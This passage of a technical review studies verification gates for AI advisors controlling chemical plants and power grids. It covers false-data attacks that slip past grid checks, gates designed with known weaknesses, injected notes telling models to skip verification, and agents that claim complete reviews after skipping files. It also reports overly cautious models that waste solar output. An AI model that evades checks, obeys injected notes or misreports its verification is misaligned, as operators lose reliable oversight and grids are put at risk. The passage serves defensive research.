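| 20 min | 45% | 89 °C | Yes |
| 30 min | 50%, the most that the cap allows | 91 °C | No |

After 30 minutes, the tank is still below its limit, but no permitted action can keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it is no longer safe because it cannot stop in time.

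The gate can avoid this by calculating, before it accepts a proposal, whether the strongest permitted cooling could still keep the tank below 90 °C afterwards. It would then accept the first two steps and reject the cut to 45%.

Rejection alone, however, would leave the flow at 50%, and the tank would keep warming by 2 °C every ten minutes, reaching 90 °C 20 minutes after the rejection. Something has to raise the flow within ten minutes of the rejection, and in Simplex that is the backup controller's role.

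The cap on changes also contributes to the problem because it slows increases in cooling as much as decreases. If a sudden increase in cooling does the process no harm, engineers can cap only the decreases. The controller could then go straight to full flow at 89 °C and bring the temperature down.

Software agents can cause harm in the same way. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email. Each action is acceptable alone, but together they can leak the passwords. A gate for this agent has to keep a record of what the agent has read. The tank's gate can rely on the current temperature and flow, which already reflect earlier steps, but it has to predict effects beyond the next step.

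TwinGridShield checks only the next action. Rafy tested single actions on single snapshots of the grid and notes that the study excludes sequences of malicious commands. An agent could open several lines one at a time, pass each check, and leave the grid with no spare capacity. The next ordinary line fault could then overload the remaining lines, even if the agent takes no further action.

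## When the advisor and the gate share false evidence

A consequence check is only as reliable as the measurements it starts from. If the chemical tank's only thermometer reads 78 °C while the tank is at 88 °C, the advisor proposes less cooling and the gate approves it, because both use the same wrong temperature. An operator may take their agreement as confirmation, although the gate has added no information about the tank.

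In *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (November 2026), Xia uses the term "shared-evidence failure" for cases where corrupted measurements or records lead a gate to approve an action that breaks the plant's real limits. The corruption may be an attack or an honest mistake. The paper concerns electricity grids, where a gate like TwinGridShield often reads the same data as the agent it checks. To tell whether two checks are independent, an operator has to know their provenance, meaning the sources, channels and records behind each one.

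### A second opinion from the same source

An operator might try to solve the problem by adding another checker. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps, using simulated changes to software systems, such as restarting a job or altering access permissions. Small language models checked each proposed change against data that was sometimes out of date, and a change went ahead only if both checks approved it. The second check used either the same model or a different one, and either the same data source or an independent copy. The table gives the unsafe-approval rate.

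| Second check | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Using a different model lowered the rate by about 11 percentage points, while using a different source lowered it by about 41. This difference matters for panels of models like the one proposed for the nuclear control room, because all the members would normally read the same plant data.

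An independent source helps only if it does not fail at the same time as the other source. When every source was out of date, two different models with two sources still approved 41% of the unsafe changes. The checker must also be able to interpret the evidence correctly. In a separate test on financial tables, one of the small models approved slightly more unsafe answers with the correct independent table (20%) than with the corrupted one (17%). The other model rejected everything.

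Agreement between reports cannot show that they come from different sources. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that software given only the reports cannot in general tell repeated evidence from independent evidence, because both can produce identical reports. In one of Bara's experiments, language-model agents wrote up to 32 reports on the same evidence, and a program combined them as if they were independent. The program's stated ranges contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32, because the ranges narrowed even though the extra reports added no new evidence. A gate therefore needs a record of where each measurement came from.

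### Releasing solar power near a voltage limit

Solar panels raise the voltage of the local power line they feed. On a sunny day with little demand, the grid operator may cap their output to keep the voltage within limits. The owner of the panels, or a company that manages many of them (an aggregator), can later ask the operator to lift the caps. In Xia's study, a request is safe if the voltage everywhere on the line stays between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value after the caps change.

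Xia simulated a standard test network with 123 connection points and 26 solar installations. One simulation served as the true grid, which neither the gate nor the proposer could see, and another, built from the operator's records, served as the operator's network twin. Xia judged every approval against the true grid, so the test, unlike Rafy's main experiment, could expose errors in the gate's model.

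The test requests were deliberately difficult. Safe requests raised the highest voltage to between 1.040 and 1.0495, and unsafe ones raised it to between 1.0505 and 1.065. The resulting percentages apply to decisions close to the limit and would be far too pessimistic for a typical day's requests.

The operator in the simulation has few trustworthy sensors, only meters at the substation and at a few switches along the line. It also has forecasts of customer demand, which are typically off by 30%. Most of its other information is telemetry that the solar units send through their vendors' cloud services.

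That channel is exposed in practice. Forescout's *Vedere Labs Uncovers Severe Systemic Security Risks in Global Solar Power Infrastructure* (2025) reported 46 new vulnerabilities in products from three of the ten leading makers of solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), attackers damaged controllers at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025 and cut the farms' communication with the grid operator, though the farms kept producing power. The attack involved no false measurements, so it shows that attackers can get access but not that anyone has used it to feed a gate false measurements.

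### How false readings pass the tests for bad data

The operator cannot measure the voltage everywhere, so software estimates it. State estimation finds the voltages that best fit all the available measurements, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. A measurement's residual is the difference between the measured value and the value the estimate implies. A broken meter's reading usually fits badly with the others, so its residual is large. Tests for bad data raise an alarm when the combined residuals, or the largest single one, exceed a threshold.

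An attacker who changes several readings consistently can avoid this. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved it for the simplified DC model of a grid. Let $z$ be the list of measurements, $\hat{x}$ the estimated state, and $H$ the matrix that converts a state into the measurements it should produce. The attacker picks any error $c$ and adds $Hc$ to the measurements. The estimate then shifts by exactly $c$, and the residuals stay the same:

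$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The attacker reports what the meters would have shown if the grid had really been in the false state. In a simulated network with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 meters to give one state variable a chosen false value. The attacker must also know the grid's current layout, which changes often. Liu and colleagues regard both requirements as real obstacles.

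Xia's attacker controls only the solar telemetry, so it can't always make the false data fully consistent. But some measurements are checked so weakly by other data that changing one alone is almost undetectable. Suppose telemetry and a forecast both put the power at some point at 100 kilowatts, with typical errors of 1 and 30 kilowatts. Estimators usually weight each source by the inverse square of its typical error, so the telemetry counts 900 times as much as the forecast. If the attacker changes the telemetry to 120, the estimate moves to 119.98. The telemetry then fits the estimate almost perfectly, and the forecast is off by about 20 kilowatts, which is less than its typical error, so no alarm goes off.

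In Xia's estimator, typically only about 1% of a change in a solar unit's reported power appears in that measurement's own residual, and the estimate absorbs the rest. The attacker's software exploits this by searching for false telemetry that brings the predicted voltage just under the limit while disturbing the tests as little as possible.

### A meter reading plus the predicted rise

Xia's proposed gate keeps the ordinary one, which approves a request if the measurements pass the tests for bad data and the network twin predicts no voltage above 1.05. It then adds readings from customers' smart meters, which reach the operator through a separate channel. For each chosen meter $j$, the gate takes the voltage reading $y_j$, adds the rise $\Delta\hat{v}_j$ that the twin predicts from the action, and requires

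$$y_j + \Delta\hat{v}_j \le 1.05$$

Suppose the voltage at one house is really 1.048, but false telemetry has lowered the estimate to 1.040. Lifting the caps would raise the voltage by 0.008. The ordinary gate adds 0.008 to 1.040, gets 1.048 and approves. The independent gate reads 1.048 from the meter, gets 1.056 and rejects the request.

A simpler check would raise an alarm if the meter reading and the estimate differ, but this works poorly because smart meters are not very accurate. In the simulation, each meter has a constant error of typically 0.3% and some random noise, so the gap of 0.008 is only about 2.4 times the typical error. A test strict enough to catch it would also raise many false alarms. The independent gate only has to determine whether the voltage could exceed the limit, not whether the estimate is wrong.

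Meter errors still limit what the gate can guarantee. If the house is at 1.044 but its meter reads 1.041, the gate calculates 1.049 and approves a request that takes the voltage to 1.052. The largest violation it can miss at a metered point is the meter's error plus the error in the predicted rise. This bound is not guaranteed at points without a chosen meter.

Xia's gate normally reads four meters, at the points where the twin predicts the largest voltage rise. False telemetry affects the predicted rise much less than the predicted voltage, because the rise depends mainly on the size of the action and the wiring of the grid. If the gate read the points with the highest predicted voltage instead, an attacker could lower the estimate at the most dangerous point until the gate no longer checked it.

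### What a small trial adds

Independent readings cannot correct a wrong prediction of the voltage rise. Suppose the meter correctly reads 1.040, but the twin predicts a rise of 0.006 when the real rise would be 0.012, because the records understate the resistance of a line. The gate calculates 1.046 and approves, although the voltage will reach 1.052.

To catch such errors, Xia's gate can first apply part of the request, called a probe. With half the request, the twin predicts a voltage rise of 0.003 but the meter shows about 0.006, which suggests that the full request would also raise the voltage more than predicted. Because the gate looks only at the change between two readings, the constant part of the meter's error cancels, though the random noise doesn't. Here the discrepancy of 0.003 is only about twice the typical noise, so the gate combines the evidence from all four meters.

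The probe must be safe even if the twin is wrong. The gate uses half the request if the voltage would stay below the limit even with a rise 1.5 times as large as predicted. Otherwise, it uses a quarter. But a quarter of the request produces only a quarter of the discrepancy, so the probe is least informative when the voltage is closest to the limit.

### Results against false telemetry

The next table gives the unsafe-approval rate of several gates under false telemetry and under one kind of record error, a solar unit listed on the wrong phase. The last column gives the false-rejection rate when nothing is corrupted.

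| Gate | Unsafe approved: false telemetry | Unsafe approved: wrong phase | Safe rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Second reading of solar telemetry plus rise | 82% | 29% | 18% |
| Comparison of smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Smart meters plus rise | 3% | 28% | 21% |
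| Probe alone | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| Smart meters plus rise, then probe | 3% | 12% | 22% |

Without the attack, the ordinary gate would have rejected 99% of these unsafe requests. The attack hardly affected the tests for bad data. It typically added 0.9 to the combined residual score, which was normally about 30 below the alarm threshold. Larger safety margins did not solve the problem, because the attacker knew the margin and aimed below it.

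The full independent gate approved 3.1% of the 147 unsafe requests, and none of those it approved would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%. With a sample of this size, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 1% to 7%. Nearly all the protection against false telemetry came from the meter readings and almost none from the probe, because the attack left the predicted rise nearly correct. Choosing the meters by predicted voltage instead of predicted rise would have increased unsafe approvals from 3% to 15%.

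The false-rejection rate of 22% is high, but every safe request in the test was within 1% of the limit. Before the probe, the gate rejected 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit and only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. An operator could reserve the meter readings for requests the twin predicts will be close to the limit, though an attacker who knew the cutoff might try to push the prediction below it.

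More meters catch more unsafe requests but also create more chances for a meter error to block a safe one. With one meter, the gate approved 19% of the unsafe requests and rejected 11% of the safe ones. With sixteen, it approved 0.2% of the unsafe requests and rejected 37% of the safe ones. More accurate meters reduce both types of error. When the typical constant error fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, the share of unsafe requests that the smart-meter check approved fell from 4.0% to 1.4%, and the share of safe requests it rejected fell from 36% to 9%.

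### The same readings inside the estimator

Xia found that a direct check using four smart meters approved 8.4% of unsafe requests under false telemetry, compared with 31.9% when the state estimator received the same meters' readings instead. A grid engineer might prefer the second approach because the estimator exists to combine measurements. To make the comparison fair, Xia tuned each gate on half of the cases to reject 10% of safe requests, then tested it on the other half, where the gates rejected 15–18% of safe requests with no significant difference between them.

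The estimator treats the four readings as just a few more among many. The false telemetry is internally consistent and has a similar stated accuracy, so it mostly determines the estimate. The extra readings typically removed only 16% of the attack's effect on the estimate at the metered points. In the house example, that would move the estimate from 1.040 to about 1.041. Adding the rise of 0.008 gives about 1.049, and the gate still approves.

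The estimator does much better when the operator gives all solar telemetry much less weight. With the assumed variance of that telemetry multiplied by 256, it approved 10.4% of unsafe requests, which is not clearly different from 8.4%. But the operator has to name the suspect channel in advance and tune the weight. The direct check is simpler to audit, but when the attacker controlled only the telemetry of the group that made the request, this estimator beat it by 8 percentage points because it could use the uncorrupted telemetry from the other units.

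### An attack on the predicted rise

The attacks so far were designed to defeat the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker design a separate attack for each gate. The attacker knew the gate's rules, its settings and which meters it would read, but not the readings. These attacks got 87% of 143 new unsafe requests past the full independent gate.

They used a weakness in how the network twin calculated the voltage rise. The twin added the requested increase to each unit's reported output and capped the sum at the unit's maximum. Suppose a 100-kilowatt unit produces 20 kilowatts, asks to produce 70 more, and falsely reports that it already produces 65. The twin caps the sum at 100, so it predicts an increase of 35 kilowatts instead of 70, and about half the real voltage rise. If the meter reads 1.045 and the real rise is 0.008, the gate calculates 1.049 and approves the request, but the voltage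 reaches 1.053.

The probe also fails to detect this. It tests half the request, 35 kilowatts, and the twin correctly predicts the effect of going from 65 to 100 because the increase is the same as from 20 to 55. The prediction is wrong only beyond the range the probe covers.

Xia fixed the weakness by calculating the rise from the caps the operator had set, which the operator knows without data from the solar units. The fix changed almost nothing in normal operation. After the fix, the attack designed for the independent gate got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 11% for the attack designed for the ordinary gate. The estimator with the extra meter readings approved 78% under the attack designed for it, and the version that treated solar telemetry as less reliable approved 36%.

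The remaining attacks mostly exploit indirect effects. For example, some inverters automatically adjust to the local voltage, so a false voltage changes the twin's prediction of their response. Most of the violations that got through were small. The independent gate approved only 1.7% of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%.

The 20% figure is a better guide to the gate's resistance than the 3.1%, because a serious attacker would study the gate. It is still not an upper limit, since the attacker chose from 18 candidate attacks for each request and a wider search might find better ones. The 87% figure also shows how easily a design can miss a dependency. Xia's gate used independent meters to avoid relying on solar telemetry, but it still relied on that telemetry for the other half of the sum.

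### Meters that share a wrong label

Power lines in this network carry up to three phases, each on its own wire with its own voltage. If the records list a solar unit on the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on a wire that the action barely affects. The smart meters don't fully solve this, because the software uses the same records to match meters to phases. The readings are correct and arrive by a separate channel, but the gate may attach them to the wrong part of the grid. This is a failure of evidence identity, like the thermometer on tank B.

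With wrong phase labels, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the full independent gate approved 12%. The probe measures the action's actual effect, so it made a large difference here, though it did not under false telemetry. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the gate could use only a quarter of the request. In those cases, the discrepancy was typically less than twice the noise.

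When a line's impedance was 60% higher than recorded, the full gate cut unsafe approvals from 24% to 10%. Cruder errors, such as wrong switch positions in the records, were less dangerous but stopped useful work, because the tests for bad data blocked every request, safe or unsafe. The operator would have to correct the records before the panels could produce more. That is reasonable if the correction takes an hour, but a lot of output could be lost if nobody knows which record is wrong.

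### Claude models with access to the meters

Xia also tested whether language models would make the same mistake as the ordinary gate. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's small, medium and large versions. Each could run the state estimator and the network twin, read up to 12 smart meters, and apply one probe of up to half the request. The software labelled each result with its source. The model could then approve the request fully or in part, reject it, or pass it to a person. For comparison, a simple script that trusted the estimate and the twin approved every unsafe request under false telemetry.

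Contrary to Xia's expectation, the models did not fail in the same way as the gate, even though their tools gave them the same false estimate. Without any gate or instructions to verify, they read smart meters in 89–100% of runs, found that the readings were higher than the estimate, and reduced, rejected or escalated the requests. None of the 174 unsafe requests under false telemetry led to a violation, so the true rate was probably below about 2% under these conditions. The attackers in these runs were easier to catch than those the gate faced, because they did not adapt to the models' checks.

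The models' caution wasted solar power. On safe requests without an attack, they released only 68–76% of the requested output, mostly because they approved only part of a request. The trusting script with the independent gate released 96%.

In another set of runs, the aggregator's request included a note that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two of the 29 unsafe requests in full without reading any meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar units instead of at the points where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. These counts are too small to rank the models, though their order matches Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), which reports that Haiku 5.5 was less resistant to prompt injection than the other two on one benchmark.

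Sonnet's error is the more instructive one for a gate designer. Sonnet used every meter reading it was allowed, so its verification would look thorough in a log. But it read the wrong meters, so Xia recommends that the gate choose them.

Wrong phase labels caused more trouble than false telemetry. Of 23 unsafe requests, Haiku let 4 end in a violation, Sonnet 1 and Opus 0. When Xia put the verification rules in the prompt, the counts became 1, 4 and 2. These changes could easily be due to chance. A script that followed the written rules exactly let 6 through. Rules simple enough to write in a prompt were cruder than the gate's statistical tests, so a model that followed them perfectly would still not have matched the gate.

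Xia then applied the independent gate to the decisions the models had made without one. It removed all three violations caused by the note and four of the five caused by wrong phase labels, and reduced the released output by at most 4 percentage points. Xia never told the models about the gate, so the experiment can't show whether a model would check less carefully if told that something else would catch its mistakes.

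### Optional and mandatory checks

In another experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent gate as a tool. A model could submit proposed caps, and if they passed, the tool returned a token valid for exactly those caps. In the voluntary version, the grid carried out whatever the model approved. In the mandatory version, it accepted an approval only with a matching token. The attack runs again included the note about verification.

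The table shows how many of 164 unsafe requests ended in a violation. Xia also ran one script that submitted only verified caps and another that never used the tool.

| Proposer | Used the tool when voluntary | Violations, voluntary | Violations, mandatory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93% of runs | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 | 14 |
| Script that verifies before it approves | 68% | 11 | 11 |
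| Script that never verifies | 0% | 72 | 0 |

Making the tool mandatory did not reduce the models' violations, and the small increases are consistent with chance. The models already used the tool almost every time, even with the note, so requiring it could change little. All but one of their violations came from actions that the tool had wrongly approved. The exception was a probe that briefly exceeded the limit by 0.01%.

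Nearly all these errors involved wrong phase labels, and most followed a small probe. Of 135 actions that passed with a quarter-size probe, 44 were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 that passed with a half-size probe. The gate uses the smaller probe when there is little room below the limit, so those cases were also harder. Even so, a better probe would probably prevent more violations for these two models than any rule about when to use the tool.

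The requirement removed all 72 violations by the script that never verified, but it also stopped all the script's useful releases because the script could not get a token. Making the check mandatory protects an operator against a proposer that skips it. The requirement reduced safe output by 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet, but neither reduction was clearly different from zero.

### How far to trust the model's own caution

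The Claude models were more careful than Xia expected, so operators have a good reason to give an advisor access to independent measurements and to label the source of each. Other models, or the same models with different tools, may not be as careful. Xia tested one family of models on one network, with tools that made it easy to compare the meter with the estimate.

Other agents accept plausible false values much more often than Xia's models did. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on tasks such as booking travel and managing files, with one tool failing in each run. The models treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91% of trials, but a believable wrong value in only 59%. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the detections in that 59% were probably due to chance.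 Telling the models in the prompt to check every result made no difference. Xia's models may have done better because they are newer, or because they had a second source to compare with the false one.

Better evidence doesn't guarantee a better decision either. When models proposed an unsafe change, Zheng and colleagues showed them fresh data from an independent source and let them reconsider once. About 70% of the proposals were still unsafe. The models had 8 to 10 billion parameters. A stronger model might well have corrected its proposals more often, but an operator cannot assume this without testing it.

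An advisor's claim to have checked something is weak evidence that it did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs either claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files. Xia's token avoids this problem because the controller can confirm that the check covered exactly the proposed action without relying on anything the advisor writes.

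## How robustness is measured

Xia's full independent gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests in one test and 87% in another, where the attacker had designed the false data to defeat it. Other choices in a study's design can change the result just as much. The table compares the main studies by five of them.

| Study | How the study detects harm | What it counts | Attacks | Source of proposals | Retained benefit |
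|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Özgüler | Simulated infidelity, compared with the incumbent | Proposals and activations | Fixed notes, and three adaptive tries | Three small open models, and a fixed program | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Loss of a safety function in the simulator | Plant outcomes | Adaptive sessions, and a fixed replay | Teams of language models | No |
| Rafy | Broken limits in a grid model | Activations | Fixed mix of four styles | Random stand-in | Yes |
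| Xia | Voltage in a separate simulated grid | Activations | Designed for the gates, but not for the language models | Prepared requests, and three Claude models | Yes |
| Burbano and colleagues | The model's answer, or the landing site in one test | Mostly proposals | Signs optimized for each model | Two vision-language models | No gate to assess |
| Dewangan and Msahli | Unsafe output that the system accepts | Accepted outputs | Fixed messages | Language models | False alarms |

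### Harm in the plant or in the text

NRT-Bench uses a fixed rule to determine harm from the state of the simulated plant. A language model also scores each turn, but only to locate where an attack began to take effect.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), a benchmark for agents that take economic actions, uses software to compare the numbers in a command with a threshold where possible, and Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the rest. Its judgments matched the consensus of human annotators 89% of the time. A judge that is wrong in 11% of cases cannot reliably measure a gate that fails in 3% of cases.

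A fixed rule for counting harm can also miss problems. Özgüler counts an update as harmful only if the statistical interval for its effect lies entirely on the harmful side of a small threshold. In the surface-code experiment, four accepted updates remained unresolved after the noise jumped faster than the gate's assumptions allowed, so the count of established harms was zero. But in three of the four, the measurements ruled out the gate's guaranteed improvement. In one of these, the guaranteed cut in the failure rate was at least 4.0 percentage points, but the actual change was between a 1.5-point fall and a 1.6-point rise.

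### Which total to divide by

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* divides violations by the number of actions an agent takes, and separately reports how often the agent doesn't act. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests, acts on 10 and breaks a limit in 5 of those. Its violation rate is 50% per action but 5% per request.

The unsafe-approval rate is calculated from a different total, the number of truly unsafe requests. An operator cannot use it alone to predict what share of approvals will be unsafe, because that share also depends on how common unsafe requests are. Suppose a gate approves 3% of unsafe requests and 80% of safe ones. If half of all requests are unsafe, about 1 approval in 28 is unsafe. If only 1% of requests are unsafe, about 1 approval in 2,600 is. An attack can raise the share of unsafe requests from 1% to 50% within minutes.

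### Stand-ins and adaptive attackers

A stand-in for the language model lets researchers send identical proposals to every gate, including proposals that a real model would rarely make. The results also stay relevant when a vendor replaces the model. But a stand-in like Rafy's cannot show how often an attack would lead a real model to make an unsafe proposal. Xia tested the gates on 1,654 prepared cases and ran live models separately.

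Fixed attacks usually understate the risk, as the adaptive notes against GPT-OSS and the false data designed for Xia's gate both showed. Adaptive attacks can also give misleading results if researchers tune them on the cases used for the final score. Xia avoided this by developing the attacks on old cases, freezing the method and then running it on new ones. Letting the attacker see the actual meter readings helped only slightly, raising the share of unsafe requests that got past the corrected gate from 20% to 23%.

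### Why rejecting everything looks safe

A gate that rejects every request has an unsafe-approval rate of 0% against any attacker, but a false-rejection rate of 100%. The two rates also add up to 100% for any gate that ignores the request and rejects a share $r$ of requests at random, since its false-rejection rate is $r$ and its unsafe-approval rate is $1 - r$. A gate is useful only if its two rates add up to clearly less than 100%.

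By this standard, the safety margins in Xia's study were worse than useless against false telemetry. With a 0.5% margin, the ordinary gate rejected 51% of safe requests and approved 71% of unsafe ones, a total of 122%. A random gate that rejected 51% of requests would have approved only 49% of the unsafe ones. The 1% margin also gives 122%. The attacker aimed below the margin, while honest requests close to the limit had no such help. The full independent gate's rates add up to 25%. (The false rejections come from runs without an attack.)

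The sum is still a crude way to compare two good gates, since one may be stricter than the other. Most gates have a threshold that engineers can adjust. In Xia's meter check, this threshold is a tolerance added to the limit of 1.05, and a larger tolerance blocks fewer safe requests but lets through more unsafe ones. To compare gates fairly, researchers first adjust them all to reject the same share of safe requests, as Xia did at 10% for the direct meter check and the state estimator.

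Repeating the comparison at many thresholds shows whether an operator can reduce unsafe approvals by accepting more false rejections. For that estimator, unsafe approvals levelled off at about 27% however strict the threshold. The gap between the gates also depended on the meters' constant error. At the 10% setting, both gates approved under 1% of unsafe requests when this error was typically 0.1%. When it was typically 0.5%, the direct check approved 25% and the estimator 66%.

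Equal false-rejection rates don't show whether the language model is worth using. To find out, it has to be compared with a simple deterministic controller that has the same measurements and the same gate. In Özgüler's largest comparison, such a controller did slightly better than Qwen. Without that baseline, Qwen's results would have looked like a good argument for using a language model.

### What zero observed harms can show

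If each trial independently causes harm with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The upper end of the two-sided 95% exact interval is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

Özgüler's gate accepted none of 12 harmful proposals under the false override. With $n = 12$, the formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate, so the gate could still fail about a quarter of the time. The mathematical guarantee is much stronger evidence for that gate than the 12 trials. The Claude models in Xia's study caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests under false telemetry, which gives a limit of 2.1%. At that rate, a plant that received one such request a day could still have seven or eight violations a year. Getting the limit below 1% takes 368 trials without harm, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,700.

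The interval accounts only for chance. In Rafy's 500 trials, the gate released no unsafe actions, which gives an upper bound of about 0.7%. But the same gate approved 30% of unsafe actions when its line limits were wrong.

### Repeated runs on the same physical case

The 2.1% upper bound also assumes 174 independent trials. Xia's trials were not independent, because the 174 requests came from 29 physical cases, each run with three models and two attackers. The wiring, meters and distance from the limit are the same in every run of a case. If those features determine the outcome, six runs of one case provide no more information than one run, so the effective sample size is 29 and the upper bound rises to 12%.

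The truth is probably somewhere in between. If outcomes on the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the 174 runs are worth

$$\frac{174}{1 + (6-1)\times 0.5} \approx 50$$

independent trials, and the limit is about 7%. The data cannot settle which correlation is right, because every run ended the same way.

More runs on the same cases would not solve this. If 1 physical case in 10 has a layout that defeats any advisor, a sample of 29 cases has about a 5% chance of containing none of them, however many times researchers run each case. Özgüler likewise notes that the 60 requests in the main toric test come from 12 workloads and are not independent. The slow-drift test has 3,864 evaluations but only 24 calibrations.

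Reusing cases works well for comparing two defenses because the features of each case affect both equally. When Xia applied the independent gate to the models' earlier decisions, it removed seven violations and added none. If the gate made no difference, each change would be equally likely to add or remove a violation, and the probability of all seven going in the same direction would be $2 \times (1/2)^7$, or 1.6%. Some of the seven may share a physical case, so the evidence is a little weaker than that.

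### When the score leaves out the harm

*Sell Me This Stock*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested eight language models as financial advisors. The researchers replayed 23-turn conversations twice, once with correct data from the models' tools and once with manipulated data. The usual quality scores hardly changed, but 65–99% of turns with manipulated data contained recommendations that did not match the user's stated risk profile.

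*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study with seven models, describes the method in more detail. The test used ten users and ten stocks, each with a risk score from 1 to 5. At every turn, the model looked up market data and news, then recommended three to five stocks. The manipulated data included false risk scores and biased headlines.

The quality score was NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which measures how well a ranking puts the most relevant items first. In a common form it is

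$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i \text{rel}_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

where $\text{rel}_i$ is the relevance of the stock in position $i$. Risk appears nowhere in the formula, so replacing a safe stock with a risky one of equal relevance leaves the score unchanged. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, manipulation lowered the score only from 0.744 to 0.723. A version with a penalty for unsuitable stocks fell from 0.467 to 0.290.

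The 65–99% figure overstates the effect of the attack. In the earlier version, 46–78% of turns contained an unsuitable stock even when the data was correct, partly because there were only ten stocks to choose from and one unsuitable stock was enough for a turn to be counted. Comparing each conversation with its clean run shows the attack's own effect. The published results for the nuclear control room have no such baseline.

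Asking the models to check their own recommendations did not help, because they used the same manipulated data for the check. In another test, a frontier model compared the data with what it had learned in training. It flagged the manipulation in 99–100% of turns, but its recommendations were no more suitable. An evaluation that counted only detections would have scored this defense as nearly perfect.

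Corrupted data affects a score when the score depends on the corrupted quantity. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tested data-analysis agents and scored whether they completed the task correctly. When tool outputs were corrupted, the success rate in one set of 118 tasks fell from 92–99% to 59–67%.

An evaluation of a control advisor can miss added risk, as the stock rankings did. If false data led the chemical tank's advisor to let the temperature rise from 80 °C to 89 °C, production and energy use might look as good as before, or better. The evaluation therefore has to score the distance to the 90 °C limit and run each case with and without the attack. The financial advisors' percentages do not apply to control, because those advisors were tested against risk profiles rather than physical limits and had no independent gate.

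### Testbeds for agents on the grid

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find the most dangerous pairs of line failures in a simulated grid with 39 connection points. The agent may simulate 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs and report 20. A hidden evaluator has the results for all pairs and gives credit only for reported pairs that the agent simulated.

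A simple script that started with the most heavily loaded lines found 52% of the 20 worst pairs. GPT-5.5 found 30%, and three open models found at most 8% each, about as many as random sampling did. One of the open models, Command-R, simulated 13% of the worst pairs but received credit for only 2%, because it usually failed to submit a report.

The benchmark also defines a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous pairs missing from the properly supported part of the report. In this test, 52 pairs count as dangerous but the report has room for only 20, so the lowest possible false-safe rate is 62%, even for a perfect agent.

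*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents deal with changes in a grid over time. In one task, the agent repairs an unstable model of a solar plant and may change only four controller settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, and Haiku 4.5 in nine. In the other task, the agent ranks ten short circuits by severity, simulates the three worst and tests countermeasures. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed this workflow in all ten runs. Every run of a task uses the same case, so the results do not measure how much success varies between cases. For a single case, ten successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100% for the success rate.

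Both benchmarks measure an agent's skill on data that has not been falsified. Robinson and colleagues found that this skill does not reliably predict how well an agent resists bad advice.

A government testbed called Stormbreaker could cover more of the gap. It tests language models and agents in power systems and industrial control. The U.S. Department of Energy's cybersecurity office developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (U.S. Department of Energy, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026). Stormbreaker builds on Mjölnir, a testbed announced in April for AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management (U.S. Department of Energy, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026).

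Stormbreaker offers two kinds of test. In configuration transfer, researchers change one or more parts of the setup, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measure the effect. This could help explain why the same guardrails protected GPT-5.4 mini but not Claude Haiku 4.5 in the nuclear simulation. In limit discovery, researchers make a scenario harder until the model fails. The point at which it fails is easier to interpret than a percentage that depends on how hard they made the test. The July announcement describes these methods but gives no results.

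### Which models researchers have tested

Most of the direct evidence comes from small or mid-sized models, such as GPT-OSS in Özgüler's tests and GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the nuclear simulation. The financial study included larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier version of the study also tested GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5.5, which Xia tested in November 2026, is the most capable model in the table's control studies.

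None of those studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 series. Cost is not much of an obstacle to testing newer models, at least in simulations of this size, since Xia's 1,500 runs with the three Claude models cost $61 in total.
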